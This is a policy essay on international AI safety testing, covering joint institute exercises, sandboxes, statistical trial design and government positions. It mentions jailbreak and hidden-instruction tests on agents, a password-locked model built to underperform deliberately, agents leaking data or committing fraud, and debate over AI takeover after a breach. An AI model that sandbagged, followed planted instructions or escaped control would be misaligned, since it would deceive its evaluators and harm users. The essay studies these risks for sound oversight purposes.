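In February 2025, Singapore led tests of two smaller open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators, mostly from the institutes with knowledge of the language, checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the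 other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, including English, the figure was 5% or less. The answers it missed most often began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For example, when a prompt asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair, the judge accepted the answer as factual and cautious, while the annotator thought it encouraged the test. A regulator who relied on this judge would have had much weaker evidence about Japanese than about English.

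Law also affected the results. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything. Two institutes can therefore run an identical test and both be right to reach different verdicts. Countries will find it easier to recognise each other's findings about hacking than about conduct that is legal in only some of them.

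The third exercise, which the institutes reported in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led one half, which tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, ignored malicious instructions hidden in a file, or did a harmless task safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of the time and the other about 23%.

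An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or mishandling its tools, so these rates do not measure danger alone. In English, execution failed in about 30% of harmless tasks. The two AI judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, more than in the language exercise, although the models and tasks were different. In one case the judges classified moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as tests move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents.

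In the other half, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks, usually with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models. By 2026 the same institute was finding large gains from 50 million tokens, so a trial's conclusions can go out of date about as fast as the models.

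On the easier of the two benchmarks, each model had mixed results on roughly half the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Two institutes that each ran such a task once could get different results by chance. A trial of whether institutes agree therefore has to compare the differences between their results with the differences one institute finds when it repeats its own test. The write-ups also differ on which model did worse when the testers made its output more random. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse and Model F was hardly affected, but UK AISI's summary reverses the two.

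### What the exercises left out

The exercises made joint testing more reliable, but they could not show that the tested models were safe or that testing made anyone safer. The institutes said their main concern was testing methods. Only the first exercise systematically compared several governments' results for the same test. In the other two, much of the measured disagreement was between human and AI judges.

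The main tests used models whose weights anyone could download, except for one closed model in the agent exercise. The institutes therefore did not have to negotiate early access, protect a developer's secrets or finish before a launch. A real international procedure is most likely to fail at these tasks. The United States is also missing from the published lists of participants for both 2025 exercises, although the hacking tests used its institute's version of a benchmark.

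Joint British and American tests supply some of the missing evidence. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and AISI lists joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. These tests show that two governments can evaluate a closed model together when they and its developer are willing. Britain's access was interrupted in 2026, which showed that this can change quickly.

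*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer case, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July and whose weights it planned to publish by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported before the weights were released, so defenders had at least a short warning. Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks. It completed none of the 41 hardest exploit tasks, while leading American models completed 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The assessment went well as a trial of speed but is less useful for testing whether evaluators agree, because a joint report gives one conclusion and readers can't tell how often the two teams would have differed if they had worked separately.

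### Sandboxes, drills and trial inspections

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some protection from penalties. Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, though several countries may share one. The European Union postponed this deadline by a year in the amendment of July 2026.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act sets out how the sandboxes work. The company and the authority agree on a plan to test the product for a limited period before it goes on the market. The authority gives advice and can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. At the end it writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the law. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for infringing the Act, but remains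 liable for any damage to others.

The national sandboxes suit a start-up with a medical chatbot better than a frontier developer, because they are for AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas the rules for frontier developers apply to the models underneath. The AI Office may now open its own sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would suit frontier developers better, but small and mid-sized companies have priority.

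A sandbox also tests whether a product complies with a rule more than whether the rule works. Companies volunteer to take part, and nobody compares them with similar companies outside the sandbox. The Commission needs the company's consent to read an exit report, and the report is made public only if the company and the authority both agree, so the least flattering reports may stay private. The annual reports that authorities must publish could be more useful, because they have to cover incidents and lessons and, where relevant, suggest changes to the Act. They should reveal whether a documentation duty has proved impossible to carry out.

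Crisis exercises can test the rules for emergencies. Officials and developers act out their response to an invented event, such as the theft of a model's weights, and observers record who calls whom and how long it takes. A drill could show, for example, how soon foreign regulators would learn of another breach like the one at Hugging Face. That would be a best-case time, though, because the participants know the date in advance and have set aside time for the drill.

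Inspections of data centres are harder to arrange but easier to score. Belfield would have inspectors check that what they find matches the reports on how a data centre's chips are used. The host of a trial could secretly plant a discrepancy for them to discover. Suppose it tampers with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and the inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that they find at least one is about

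1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

If the host chooses which racks the inspectors see, they may have no chance of finding a violation. The people running the trial could also count false alarms and record which commercial secrets the inspectors came across, which would give companies evidence, rather than just a promise, about how well their secrets would be protected. The trial could not show whether a country has another, undeclared data centre.

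### American states as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers compare places that happen to have different rules. CSIS describes American states as test beds for AI policy, and their bills have varied. New York legislators proposed mandatory outside evaluation but later dropped it. California legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and later removed it, while Illinois legislators kept theirs. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has this requirement.

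So far, state legislation has mostly tested which bills can become law. It is much harder to learn which laws work, because the same few developers operate in every state. When audits begin in Illinois in 2028, an audit of a company's security will also affect the models people use in Texas, so Texas can't serve as a comparison group. The states are also copying each other's laws, which is convenient for developers but leaves fewer differences to study.

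Reporting deadlines may be an exception. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Researchers could compare the two reports to see how much the developer learned in between, and whether the early version was accurate enough to help anyone. They wouldn't need a second group of companies, because each incident would produce both reports. However, both states would have to share confidential reports, and their definitions would have to overlap.

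### Why six developers are too few

The most convincing way to learn whether a rule reduces harm would be a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides which developers follow the rule, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Researchers in Gujarat could do this with hundreds of factories, but the handful of frontier developers is too few for such a trial.

Suppose six take part and a lottery puts three of them under a new testing rule. After a year, all three have better safeguards than all three of the others. A permutation test asks how often chance alone would give a result this extreme. The number of ways to choose three developers out of six is

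6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

If the rule made no difference, each of these 20 splits would have been equally likely. Only one puts the three best developers under the rule. A two-sided test also counts the opposite split, in which the three worst are under the rule, because the researchers would have found that just as striking. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rule has no effect, is therefore

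2 / 20 = 0.10

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. With six developers split evenly into two groups, no outcome can reach it, however well the rule works. Eight developers would be just enough, since there are 70 possible splits and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten there are 252 splits, and the smallest p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. But getting that result requires a perfect separation between the groups. If researchers rank the ten developers and one pair of neighbours is out of order, the p-value doubles to about 0.016. Ten frontier developers are also about as many as anyone could recruit, and some would refuse.

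Rare harms make matters worse. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year, and the rule cuts it to 5%. (These numbers are invented.) With five developers in each group, the chance that nobody has an incident is

0.9<sup>5</sup> × 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 46%

Almost half of all such trials would end with nothing to compare, even if the rule halved the danger. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need around 430 developer-years in each group, or 86 years with five developers per group. A catastrophe is presumably far less likely than 10% a year, so a trial that waited for catastrophes would take much longer, and nobody would want the catastrophes it needed to produce a result.

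The rule also has spillover effects on developers outside the group it applies to. Engineers change jobs, companies copy each other's safeguards, and an evaluator who finds a jailbreak in one model will try it on the next. If the unregulated group improves for these reasons, the rule will look less useful than it is. Spillovers can also make the rule look more useful than it is. Customers might leave regulated developers whose releases are late, and unregulated rivals might then rush to win them. Part of the rule's apparent safety benefit would then come from the unregulated group becoming more dangerous.

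### Randomising evaluators and releases

A trial can draw lots for something more numerous than developers. Each one releases several models and major updates a year. Suppose six developers each have four releases, and for every developer a lottery picks two that will get an extra outside evaluation. There are six ways to choose two releases out of four, so for all six developers together there are

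6<sup>6</sup> = 46,656

possible outcomes of the lottery. The smallest two-sided p-value falls to about 0.00004. Because each developer's releases are compared with its other releases, it also matters much less that some companies are more careful than others. Politically this is easier as well, since every developer faces the same treatment and none can complain that a rival escaped the rule.

Spillovers remain a problem. A developer that learns something from the extra evaluation of its spring model will probably apply it to its summer model, even if the lottery gave the summer model no extra evaluation. That would shrink the measured difference, so a finding that extra evaluation helps would be fairly persuasive, but a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret.

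Researchers would have to measure something more common than disaster, such as how many hours a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards. This is a reasonable substitute for measuring harm from misuse by outsiders, but a poor one for accidents inside the company.

Governments can also assign evaluators at random, which doesn't require any model to be released untested. If two institutes chosen by lot test the same model without seeing each other's results, the differences between those results measure how far one country can rely on another's evaluations, which is the most important question for mutual recognition.

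### A one-year trial

The following trial could start with existing institutes and would need no treaty. All the numbers are suggestions.

Six institutes would take part, for example the EU's AI Office and the institutes of Britain, Singapore, Japan, Australia and the United States. Six developers would each submit four releases, at least one of them before its public release, since the earlier exercises hardly touched unreleased models. Every release would get one assessment, and half of them, two per developer, would get a second from another institute. That makes 36 assessments, or six per institute. An independent organiser would draw lots for the releases and the institutes. If each assessment takes 20 business days, one team could complete an institute's share in about half a year.

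The main task would be a test of hacking ability, with a threshold agreed on by all six institutes, such as taking over a small company's undefended network without human help. The institutes should choose a threshold that probably only some of the models will cross, because they can easily agree about models far above or below it. The evaluators would also attack each model's safeguards in English and one other language. They would register the prompts, token limits and scoring method in advance, and keep the questions secret. The American institute has experience with secret questions. FedScoop reported that Scale AI, the institute's partner on a new set of 600 chemistry questions, kept them from the models so that the results could be trusted.

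The institutes could agree and still be wrong, so the trial needs some cases with a known answer. The organiser would give every institute two copies of an open-weight model, one of them trained to do badly on hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password. The institutes would not know which copy this was. AISI has already run a game of this type to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

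After each release, a separate team would spend up to 40 hours trying to get past the safeguards, without knowing whether the model had received one assessment or two.

| Question | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the institutes carry out the procedure? | Assessments finished within 20 business days, with the promised access | Fewer than 30 of 36 |
| Do they agree? | Pairs of institutes that place a model on the same side of the threshold | Fewer than 11 of 12 |
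| Are they right? | Institutes that correctly identify the altered copy | Fewer than 5 of 6 |
| Does a second assessment improve safeguards? | Hours needed to get past them | None, because the trial is too small to rule out a benefit |

The standard for agreement is strict because 12 pairs is a small sample. Institutes that would disagree about 30% of models have only about a 9% chance of passing, while those that would disagree about 5% have an 88% chance. Even 12 agreements out of 12 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 22%, so success would justify only recognition for this kind of test, with continued spot checks.

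The whole trial should stop at once if a model under test reaches an outside system, or if weights or secret questions leak. It would resume only after people who don't work for the participants had reviewed the cause. An institute that found a dangerous ability would tell the developer and the participating governments immediately, whatever the lottery had decided. Individual tests could end early once the estimate is precise enough, and AISI has published software that does this. A second disagreement between institutes would mean the agreement test had failed, and the organisers should then pause new assessments until the teams have compared logs and found the reason. The organisers should not end the trial early on the strength of good results, since six agreements in a row can easily be luck.

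The organisers would publish the initial results, obtained separately before any joint debugging, and the explanations that followed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly asks developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ.

Developers who volunteer are likely to be the more cooperative ones, so a law would probably meet more delays and refusals than the trial, and governments would learn more from a failed trial than from a successful one. If willing developers and institutes can't finish on time, governments should fix staffing and access before they write deadlines into law. If the institutes finish but disagree, or miss the altered copy, no country should accept another's clean result on that test in place of its own. Governments need not wait for the trial's outcome to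 impose duties that don't depend on the test, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights.

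## Whether the United States, China and other states would take part

A trial needs only a few willing institutes and developers, but binding rules would need the governments of the United States and China, which have power over nearly all frontier developers. Both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but the United States did not sign the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025. China, India and the EU were among the 60 countries and organisations that did, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). Britain did not sign either and complained that the text did too little about national security, so a government that stays out may want stronger rules.

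| | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Paris declaration, February 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain | Yes | No | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For the two texts of 2026, the table shows only the first signers. None of the four is binding.

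### The United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company that trains frontier models should monitor what the models can do and how they behave, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure staff fix the problems.

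The outside auditor is the part of the accord closest to the independent evaluation in the Call for Control. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that laws may eventually require the same measures. Even without a law, the board committee could matter, because directors who have read an auditor's warning can't later claim they weren't warned.

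The administration has gone further on incident reporting. In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until mid-February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI. The task force is planning a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

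Two days later, Clayton indicated that the task force was considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The administration might therefore impose a duty on American companies similar to one in the Call for Control. But the reports would go to the US government, which would decide what to tell other countries.

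Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, but he rejected regulations that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he spoke to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, and reports of his wording differ. Bloomberg's report, printed in Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, says he opposed any form of "robust regulation", while AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* has "globalist regulation". "Robust" would mean that he also rejected a strong American law, whereas "globalist" would mean that he was objecting to an international regulator and Congress could still pass such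 a law.

The next day, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this. Trump seems willing to accept limits that the United States sets for itself or negotiates directly with Beijing, but not limits set by an international body.

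### China

Chinese leaders speak more favourably about regulation. Xi said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, AFP reported. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

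China also published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. These proposals give a large role to the United Nations and developing countries. They focus much more on cooperation and access to the technology than on outside inspection of developers.

The Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, that the world needs an efficient international body with enforcement powers. Zeng thought it better to slow down slightly and build solid foundations for safety than to rush.

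On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that warned of an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI improving itself at an accelerating rate, after which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay probably makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss loss of control with foreigners, but it doesn't call for a slowdown or commit them to anything. Chinese companies are meanwhile pressing ahead, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

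China's commercial interests could conflict with some of the proposed rules. Its developers promote open-weight models, partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt them (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Rules that kept the most dangerous models on their developers' servers would hurt these companies most. A general slowdown might suit China better, because it would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Trump suspects as much, saying in September that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

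The firmest agreement between the United States and China covers only a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced it in almost identical sentences after Trump and Xi met in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese version still uses "AI". Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for telling the other side about one. The leaders were due to settle the details in Shenzhen, but China's published record of that meeting is short and adds little.

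### The EU and Britain

The EU already has binding rules, and its companies would benefit if competitors elsewhere faced similar ones. Britain has an experienced institute but no comparable law. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. He plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

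The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement or insist on weakening it. Britain also needs the US government's goodwill to test American models before release, which makes it harder for Burnham to press Trump.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, including leaders of eight other countries, Bessent, and executives of seven companies. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color published a detailed account of the call's terms, based on a statement from Macron's office.

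The signers promised to create a common framework for evaluating models, building on the work of the Network of national AI institutes. Evaluators would focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Signers would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

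Developers promised to disclose their models' known abilities, limitations and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Liability could give companies a reason to be careful even where no regulator tests their models, but governments would have to write it into law.

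A public repository would help countries that cannot test models themselves, and the standard format would make results easier to compare. The repository's weakness is its exception for sensitive results. If an evaluator finds that a model can hack into power stations, foreign governments urgently need to know, but the evaluator has good reason not to publish the details. The repository would therefore need a confidential section for governments, and its members would have to agree on who could read it.

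The Élysée's statement gave no timetable for these promises and no sanctions for breaking them, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reported that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first countries to sign. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU has the strictest AI rules.

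Ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. That was triple the original number of governments but apparently hardly any more companies.

The companies disagree about how fast to develop AI. The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Commercial interests may explain part of this. A developer that already pays for outside evaluations would benefit if its rivals had to pay too, and Nvidia sells more chips when everyone builds faster. Opinions also differ within Meta, whose chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity could lose control to superintelligent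 AI.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres asked UN member states to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. However, the summit ended with a call for member states only to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the work would fall to a successor who may have other priorities.

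WAM (2026) reported that Guterres asked for common terminology, assessments that countries could compare, and shared lessons from serious incidents, rather than a single approach for every country. He also wanted countries to be able to test AI in their own conditions, and has proposed a global fund to help them. Local testing is a practical concern for countries without frontier developers, because developers in California are unlikely to test whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili unless someone asks.

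Many of these countries also want more AI sooner. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread more quickly, especially in the global South. A regime that offers poorer countries only restrictions will probably attract fewer of them than one that also offers computing power, training and early access to defensive tools.

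### Objections to international rules

Trump and his officials often argue that rules would slow down careful countries and help their rivals. Trump told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", and added that China "has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

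Trump is wrong about the guardrails. China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, although largely to control what the chatbots say. The broader worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on the rule. Trump has put the American lead at a year or more. A 30-day review before release would use up at most a twelfth of a one-year lead, and less if the developer worked on its next model in the meantime. Security rules would help preserve the lead, since a rival that steals a model's weights catches up immediately. The worry is much more serious for a long pause that only one side observes, so supporters of a pause need better ways to verify compliance than countries have today.

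Smaller companies have reason to fear that the largest ones will write the rules. In August 2026, the White House discussed rules for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, then kept the rulebook private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. The September accord has the same problem, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. An international body could repeat the problem on a larger scale, since a company would need to win over only one standard-setter instead of thirty.

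Governments can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by publishing draft rules, paying evaluators from a source that companies don't control, and exempting developers far behind the frontier. Companies that can afford large teams of lobbyists would still have an advantage. That is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but a poor reason to have none, because without public rules the same companies set their own standards and decide when to change them.

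Governments could begin by sharing test methods, non-sensitive results and warnings about incidents, such as an AI agent that has escaped and is attacking foreign banks. Such a warning need not reveal how the agent was trained. Some critics doubt that states would share secrets at all, and Trump has said about China that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". But he said this on the day the US and Chinese governments announced their incident channel, so he evidently did not regard every exchange of information as opening up.

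The objection still applies when the incident itself is the secret. If a military model escapes, a warning would reveal that the model exists and roughly what it can do. Its owner might prefer to say nothing and hope nobody traces the attack. The objection also applies to inspections of data centres and of the security around model weights.

Poorer states could end up under rules they had no part in writing. Guterres warned in Bridgetown that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the institutions created after the Second World War are not equipped for this. However, staying outside a regime would give these states no more influence, because companies and the governments that control them already decide who can use the best models. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued at the summit that only governments willing to legislate can rein in this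 concentration of power.

Including every country conflicts with acting quickly, because negotiations among more than 190 governments could take years and developers release new models every few months. One compromise would be to let all countries help decide on standards and receive warnings, while a smaller group with the necessary staff does the tests. The smaller group would need an obligation to report its findings to the others, who would otherwise have little basis for their votes on standards.

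Another objection is that the evidence of danger is too weak to justify any such regulation. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers on technology and the environment who claim no special knowledge of AI, finds little evidence in cases like the Hugging Face breach that models act of their own volition. They expect the new risks to resemble the old ones and useful measures to be less sweeping than either side imagines. They also accept that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with software that has no will of its own.

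Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the American government's AI institute until 2026, draws the opposite conclusion from the same breach. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he thinks the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. However, the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks they should probably slow down now. This estimate is an expert's judgement, and other experts disagree.

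Governments can agree on tests and incident reports before they settle this dispute. Both measures are useful against ordinary criminals and would produce the evidence that sceptics say is missing. A speaker at a United Nations meeting on AI and cyber operations argued that no single country or organisation could close the gap in evidence alone. The sceptics' objection is much stronger against an expensive measure such as a long halt to development, which would be hard to justify if models are only another tool for criminals.

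### A coalition without Washington or Beijing

Willing countries could start without the United States, China or both. Their markets, their testers and their place in the chip supply chain could give them influence.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. By the earlier calculation, countries that account for about 9% of a developer's revenue could be enough to make it comply. The EU, Canada, Japan and a few others would together probably exceed that share for most large developers. Chinese developers that earn little in those countries would have less reason to comply.

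The American government could also retaliate. Trump said in Shenzhen of attempts to control AI that "we won't allow that to happen", and he has used tariffs in other disputes. A coalition would be in a stronger position if it applied the same modest conditions to every company, including its members' own, and avoided rules that looked like a tax on American products.

Shared tests would be easier to organise. The coalition's institutes could examine any model that is on sale or available to download, which covers most Chinese frontier models. They could publish the results together and warn one another about weaknesses. They could not count on access to closed American models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Paris Call to help independent experts evaluate their models, but the US government could still block this, as it did for Britain in September.

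Chips offer the most powerful form of pressure, but the United States controls most of it. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The day before, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. The agreement is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative whose founding *Pax Silica Declaration* presents reliable supply chains as essential to its members' economic security. Governments could in theory add safety conditions to such an arrangement, but it currently serves to protect the members' technology and supplies.

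The Netherlands signed the Paris Call and is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. A coalition that used ASML's position against the United States would risk a severe trade conflict and harm its own members, who need the chips. Chip controls are already in use against China and may become less effective over time. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy while China builds its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

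Countries that do not want to depend on the United States or China could also build a frontier model together. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others urged mid-sized economies to do so, in a blueprint described in Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). They warned that countries without their own advanced models, or the hardware to train them, would have to choose between dependence and weakness. Washington's decision to switch off two Anthropic models in June 2026 made this warning more persuasive. A joint project would give the coalition a developer it could regulate fully, and an alternative if American models became unavailable. But it would need enormous funding and probably many American chips, so Washington could still delay it.
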